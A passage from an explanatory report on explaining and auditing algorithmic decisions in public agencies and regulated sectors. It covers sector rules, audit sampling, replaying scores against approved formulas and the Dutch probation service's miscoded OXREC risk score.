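Record-keeping periods look equally arbitrary. American lenders must keep records for 25 months, employers will have to keep them for three years in Colorado and four in California, and the EU sets a six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems. None of these periods is based on how serious the decision is or how long someone has to challenge it.

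### Whether accuracy can replace explanation

Many people accept an unexplained AI system in medicine if it has proved accurate, but would not accept one in criminal sentencing. The philosopher Alex John London defended the medical position in 2019. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. If careful trials show that a program finds more tumours than radiologists do, patients could die while doctors wait for an explanation before using it.

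Medicine also has better ways to check accuracy. A biopsy soon shows whether the program was right about a tumour, and the doctor and patient want the same thing from it. In sentencing, nobody can observe whether a person in prison would have reoffended if free. Researchers usually count new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly only about 65 per cent of the time, and that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well.

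A judge can't set a sentence from a prediction of the defendant's behaviour alone, even a perfect one, because she also has to decide what punishment the offence deserves. A defendant who is punished more severely for what he is expected to do is entitled to reasons that he can challenge.

An accurate medical model can still be unsafe to use if its accuracy depends on treatment that the model would change. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma *lowered* the risk of death, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Using the prediction to send such patients home could have killed some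 of them. The researchers couldn't rule out that the neural network had learned the same pattern, or others like it, so they decided against using it on patients.

A program shown to be accurate at one hospital may be less accurate at another. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that, in their test, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed the condition.

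Accuracy can replace the part of an explanation that describes how the model works inside if independent evaluators have tested the system where it will be used, the tests measured the results of acting on its output, and someone can soon see when it is wrong. A tumour detector can meet these conditions, but it still has to show the doctor which scan it read and where it found the tumour, because otherwise she can't notice if the scan belongs to another patient.

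The sector matters less than whether a decision only needs a correct prediction or also has to choose between people's claims. If it chooses between claims, the organisation owes reasons however accurate the system is. In medicine, a program that decides which of two patients gets a donated liver may predict survival very accurately, but the patient who doesn't get it can reasonably ask why survival should count for more than time on the waiting list. In criminal justice, a DNA match resembles a diagnosis, since laboratories can test the software on samples whose source they know. Even so, the New Jersey court let the defence examine the code.

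### The sectors side by side

| Sector | Who may demand an explanation | What it must contain | What record the rules require | Where a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, United States | Any applicant the lender refuses | The principal factors actually scored, but not how or why they counted | Application data and notice, usually for 25 months | Nowhere |
| Medical advice software exempt from US device rules | Nobody, but the developer must make the basis available to the clinician | Purpose, inputs, method, data, study results and gaps in the patient's data | None for each recommendation under the FDA's test | The clinician makes every final decision |
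| AI scribes, Ontario | Nobody, under the rules the auditor examined | Nothing specified | No sign-off required | Guidelines tell the doctor to check each note |
| Hiring, Colorado from 2027 | Applicants and employees with an adverse outcome | A plain-language account of the outcome, with details left to new rules | Records for three years | On review, after the outcome |
| Hiring, California from 2027 | People about whom software decides without real human involvement | The system's logic and how the employer used its output | Hiring data for four years | Nowhere, but involving a person properly avoids the privacy rules |
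| Relief grant, South Africa | Anyone whose rights the decision harms | Written reasons | None set by the 2025 ruling | No person has to examine each application; the ruling requires appeals to consider new evidence, pending the government's appeal |
| Sentencing, Wisconsin | The defendant | The score, its inputs and written warnings, but not the weights | The report given to the court | The judge, who must have independent reasons |
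| Air passenger screening, EU | The passenger, in general terms; a court, in full | How the screening works; the criteria themselves in court, unless state security prevents it | Enough for a court to examine the criteria and evidence | A person reviews every match before the authorities act |

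## Testing whether the requirements are met

An organisation can adopt good rules and break them for years without noticing, so someone has to check that it follows them. In government, this is usually the job of an inspectorate or the *supreme audit institution*, the country's independent public auditor. An agency's internal auditors can check in the same way.

Public auditors used to have little guidance on machine learning. According to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, the audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a catalogue of audit tests to fill the gap. AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* describes the catalogue as a set of topics chosen by risk, with methods for testing them and a spreadsheet that guides the auditor through the work. Users need some knowledge of quantitative methods but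 don't have to be machine learning experts.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in 2021. The framework groups its questions under governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor can use it to plan the work and use the catalogue to choose the tests.

### What an auditor needs and a claimant does not

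The table compares what the invented benefit agency's claimant needs with what its auditor needs.

| | The claimant | The auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Her own, in ordinary words | Every stored input in the sampled cases, with its source and date |
| The model | Which facts affected her result, and what would have changed it | The approved formula, the program code and the history of changes |
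| Other people | Nothing, because their files are private | Results for all 40,000 claims, with age, sex and country of birth |
| Timing | Before her deadline to object | Months later is acceptable if the records still exist |
| Power | Someone who can change the decision | The right to demand documents and publish findings |

The auditor has to check that the claimant received a letter in plain language, even though the auditor doesn't need one. Complaints and successful appeals are also useful evidence, because a claimant may know that a stored fact is false.

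### Finding every system

An auditor who starts from an agency's own list of AI uses will miss any that the agency forgot to include. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines the inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The public could see at most 61, because the other 65 were too sensitive to publish or counted as research.

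The auditors checked whether staff had filled in the required fields in the inventory and whether the dates were consistent. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. The auditors then looked for missing systems by reading other documents and questioning the officials responsible. They found that the inventory left out several AI tools the IRS had under contract to help build criminal cases. These omissions are more serious than leaving out an office tool, because a criminal case can send someone to prison.

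Other auditors have found similar gaps. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the Australian state's transport department lacked a full view of the AI systems it was using, and that the department in charge of the state's AI policy had only a limited view of what other agencies were doing.

A system can also be missing because the agency doesn't think of it as AI. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid reports that the Dutch probation service said its main risk score was not an AI system, because the score doesn't keep learning. The inspectors disagreed. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the same score in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

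An auditor can avoid this argument by asking for every program that scores, ranks, selects or summarises people's cases. The Dutch inspectors asked about algorithms, and the service listed seven. The auditor should then compare the answer with contracts, software invoices and what officers have on their screens. The 2024 Dutch survey relied on organisations to report their own systems and had no such check.

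### Checking the legal basis and the owner

For each system, the auditor asks which law allows the agency to use it and checks whether the system does only what that law permits. The invented agency's model is allowed only to choose claims for officers to examine, so if the software also suspends payments, the agency has exceeded its legal power. The auditor should also compare the threshold in the software with the one the minister approved.

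She then asks who can change the system, who can stop it and who answers for its mistakes. Many organisations can't answer these questions. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) tested nine algorithms against a set of basic requirements, and only three met them all. The justice ministry's migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without an agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone with that access could change a weight and so affect thousands of decisions.

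The auditors chose the nine algorithms partly because the risks were high, and they mixed simple systems with complex ones, so these results don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fall short.

### Reading the documents

The next step is to read the impact assessments, test results and instructions, and check that they describe the version in use. In an audit published in 2025, the Australian National Audit Office found that the country's tax office had 43 AI models of its own in production in May 2024. In August, 74 per cent of the tax office's models in production had no completed data ethics assessment, although its own rules required one. The auditors also found no evidence that anyone was monitoring the performance over time of 14 models the tax office had recently built and deployed.

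If an assessment is missing, the office can't demonstrate that the model is fair, so the auditor has a reason to test it. The model may still turn out to be fair. For example, Queensland's transport department had not carried out a dedicated ethical risk assessment for QChat, a chatbot for staff, or for the roadside cameras that detect drivers using phones or not wearing seatbelts. An auditor who only counted missing documents would have rated the two systems the same, even though people review the possible offences that the cameras detect, while the department had no adequate safeguards for QChat.

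Queensland's AI traffic cameras predate the state policy that requires an ethical assessment. Even so, the department "does not know whether all ethical risks" are under control, according to the audit quoted in iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

A document can also exist but not cover the system. The Dutch probation service had a data protection assessment for its advisory work as a whole, but the assessment did not mention the algorithms.

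### Following cases from input to letter

The auditor should then draw a sample of cases from the payment system, because a sample of records would miss any decision that nobody recorded. She follows each case through the audit trail. For the invented agency's claimant, she would compare the tax office's file with the stored figure, the stored figure with the 1 that the model received, and the score with what the officer saw. She would then check the officer's reason and the letter. These checks would reveal that the tax figure was for the wrong month.

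The size of the sample depends on how rare a fault she wants to find. Suppose 2 per cent of records are faulty. The chance that a randomly chosen record is sound is 0.98, and the chance that n of them are all sound is 0.98ⁿ. To have at least a 95 per cent chance of meeting a faulty one, she needs:

1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3

She must therefore sample 149 records, which would take about 75 hours at half an hour each. If she finds no fault, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of records are faulty. Since 2 per cent of 40,000 claims is 800, hundreds of records could still be faulty. If she does find a fault, she needs a larger sample or a targeted search to find out how many other records it affects.

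She should also draw a separate 149 from the decisions that left people worse off. If she draws 149 from all 40,000 claims, only about 20 will be among the 5,500 that the model flagged, and she will have only about a one in three chance of seeing a fault that affects 2 per cent of flagged claims.

### Replaying the cases

A fault in the formula itself affects most cases in the same way, so a few well-chosen cases can reveal it. Suppose someone swapped two weights when installing the agency's model, so that a late report adds 0.8 and an income mismatch adds 1.2. The claimant has two late reports and a mismatch:

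z = −3.0 + 0.8 × 2 + 1.2 × 1 = −0.2

This gives a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.55. Both are above the threshold of 0.40, so the system flags her claim either way. The record is complete, and the officer sees a believable score. The test of her letter also succeeds, because removing one late report or the mismatch would still clear the flag. The only error in the letter is the statement that a late report counts for more than a difference in income.

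Only a replay reveals the fault. The auditor has to run the case in the agency's installed copy and also calculate the score herself from the approved formula, because the installed copy contains the fault and will give 0.45 again. She shouldn't rely on a supplier for this, although Ontario let the suppliers of its AI scribes produce their own test results.

The swap does change the result for other people. A claimant with three late reports and nothing else should score 0.65 but scores 0.35, so no officer looks at her claim. Someone with a mismatch, three changes of address and no late reports should score 0.33 but scores 0.43, and faces a check for no good reason.

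The model is small enough for the auditor to test every combination of inputs. There are 72 combinations if she allows up to five late reports and up to five changes of address. The swap changes 60 of the scores but only four of the flags, so an agency that monitored only its flags could easily miss it. Some combinations are common and others hardly ever occur, so the share of claimants affected is not four out of 72.

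### The Dutch probation service's risk score

A mistake of this kind went unnoticed in the Netherlands for seven years. The probation service advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. Its officers must use OXREC, a formula that uses 13 facts, such as age, employment and drug use, to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. In 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year. The formula produces a percentage and a label. For reoffending of any kind, the risk is "low" below 30 per cent, "medium" from 30 to 50 and "high" above 50.

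Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice inspectorate, examined the service from January to October 2025. It read the program code and design documents and found three faults:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round. Prisoners' scores were too low and other people's too high.
- It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swapped formulas, these people happened to get the right one.
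- In the calculation for reoffending of any kind, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of the published 0.571, so drug users' scores were too low.

The version history showed that all three faults dated from 2018, when the service started using OXREC.

The service had also adapted the formula badly. The original version counts severe mental illness, such as psychosis, as a risk factor. The Dutch version scores everyone as if they had no such illness, because the researchers who tested the formula on Dutch data had no information about mental illness. The original also uses migration background. The service dropped that question to avoid discrimination, but gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the question's weight, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners in the original data were migrants.

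Those data covered 37,100 people imprisoned between 2001 and 2009, and the service never recalculated the weights for the people it advises on. It also changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 facts. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant doing at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after one's own children. A person who reoffended had a 75 per cent chance of scoring higher than one who did not in Sweden, compared with 68 per cent in the Dutch test. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

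To measure the combined effect, the inspectors calculated the label for all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it. For reoffending of any kind, the label was wrong in 21 per cent of combinations. It was too low in 14.4 per cent and too high in 6.7 per cent. For violent reoffending, about 6 per cent of the labels were wrong.

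As with the 72 combinations at the invented agency, these figures are not shares of real people. Public accounts have made this unclear. The inspectorate's press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), refers to errors in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", a higher figure that it presents as a share of actual cases. Nobody has published the number of people who received a wrong label.

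### Why nobody noticed

The service was fairly open about OXREC. Researchers had published the formula, officers' reports to the courts included the score, and the inspectors found 97 published judgments that mentioned it. But the published formula was correct, so reading it could not reveal a fault in the code. The study on Dutch data could not reveal one either, because it tested the formula and not the service's software.

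Nobody inside the service was in a position to find the mistake. No single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and the people who understood them were spread across three organisations. The service ran too few software tests, and after 2018 it never checked the predictions against what people went on to do. Officers saw the percentage but not the weights, and they often don't learn whether someone has reoffended. On average, the scores for reoffending of any kind were about five or six percentage points off, and an officer has no reason to question 34 per cent when the right answer is 39. Anyone who had calculated one prisoner's score from the published formula would have found that it didn't match the score the service was using.

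### What followed

The inspectorate warned the service's directors in July 2025. The directors had the swapped formulas corrected that autumn, and the service stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), officers now rely on a structured assessment and, for example, a second opinion from a colleague. The service wants to bring OXREC back after checking all the software. The inspectors found no coding faults in the three tools for sexual offences, which the service still uses.

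A member of parliament asked why the service had not stopped using the tool sooner. The state secretary answered that a pause affects the daily work of many officers and that preparing for it took time (Struijs and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). As a result, officers kept using a tool with known faults for about seven months after the warning. The state secretary promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

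The ministry also says it can't establish whether the faults led to different advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgment. That is true, but the service can still recalculate the scores in cases where it kept the answers. It seems to have kept at least some of them, since the inspectors remark that it could have retrained OXREC on the data it has collected since 2018. It could then list the people whose label was wrong, and another officer could review the advice for anyone on the list who is still in prison or under supervision.

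Jessica Westerik, director of one of the three organisations, told a television programme that she couldn't rule out that the faults had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). It is hard to see how she could judge the likelihood without a recalculation of real cases.

### Comparing groups

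A correct calculation can still treat groups unfairly, so the auditor also compares results across groups. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OXREC's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the Dutch version doesn't ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister argued that the score reflects social and economic status. Neither reply rules this out, because a neighbourhood score can indicate both status and ethnicity. Over the next five years, the service did not measure whether OXREC discriminated.

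The inspectorate considers the use of neighbourhood and income unlawful unless the service can meet strict conditions, such as showing that these data substantially improve the predictions. The service itself wrote that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average, and such a small effect does little to justify keeping it. The ministry has left the question of discrimination to further research.

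The Dutch auditors found similar neglect in 2022. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. The National Office for Identity Data couldn't independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination.

At the invented agency, 5 per cent of correct claims from people born in the country were flagged for a check, compared with 15 per cent of correct claims from people born abroad. To find such a gap, the auditor has to draw claims at random from both groups and establish which are correct. If she has 40 correct claims from each group, she can expect about two flags in the first and six in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 from each, she can expect about 10 and 30, a difference that would hardly ever arise by chance. The agency may not record where people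 were born, so she may need the national statistics office to link the claims to data on birthplace.

### Interviewing the officers

Interviews show how people use a system, which may differ from the instructions. The probation service's training material told officers that the algorithms only support their judgment. Of the five officers the inspectors interviewed, some gave OXREC the same weight as their own assessment, said it left them with less to think about and justify, or let it decide doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score.

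Five officers are too few to represent the service, but other evidence supported the same conclusion. A training podcast told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. The software displayed the score immediately before officers entered their final assessment, which matched the score in 78 per cent of cases. The match alone proves little, since officers might have made the same assessments without OXREC, but together with the podcast and the screen design it gives good grounds for concern.

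An auditor should talk to officers without their managers in the room and ask about particular cases. "When did you last disagree with the score?" is a better question than "Do you feel free to disagree?", because the auditor can look up the answer in the audit trail. A test with planted errors would then show how often officers catch a wrong output.

### What an audit can miss

An audit can confirm that an agency has recorded its policy accurately even when the policy is bad. Even if the invented agency passes every test, its threshold still sends officers to check 2,475 people a year whose claims are correct. Robodebt's software would have passed a replay too, because it averaged people's income exactly as its designers intended. An auditor could have caught the problem only by comparing the rule with the law.

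Auditors often have to stop there. British law, for example, bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of the government's policy objectives. But an auditor can publish a policy's effects, such as the 2,475 needless checks, and leave parliament to decide whether they are acceptable.

Lack of access also limits testing. If an agency can't examine its supplier's software, its auditor may not be able to either, unless the contract gives her that right. She also needs someone at the agency who can explain the system. When the IRS cut staff in 2025, its research and statistics group lost 63 employees who had been working on AI.

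The auditors may themselves lack the skills to test AI tools. The head of the Australian National Audit Office writes that the office will concentrate on how agencies govern AI while it learns to test the tools more deeply. Its audit therefore shows how well the tax office managed its models, but not whether the models calculated correctly. A similar audit of the Dutch probation service would have found the missing assessments and unclear responsibilities, but probably not the swapped formulas.

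Technical audits take much longer, however. The Dutch inspectors spent ten months on one service and studied four algorithms closely, while the Australian tax office had 43 models. A sensible compromise is to check the documents for every system but recalculate scores only for those that can leave people worse off. An auditor can recalculate scores from a simple formula in a spreadsheet.

Most auditors can only recommend changes. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations in March 2026, but by December 2025 it had carried out only two of the 16 recommendations in three earlier reports that covered its use of AI. An agency could bind itself more firmly by requiring that a system stop if a replay doesn't match the approved formula, and stay off until an auditor has tested the correction.

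Stopping a system also has disadvantages. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An agency should therefore decide before launch how its officers would work without the model. The invented agency could have its officers pick claims at random for a few weeks, which would also give it the random sample it needs to estimate errors in unflagged claims.
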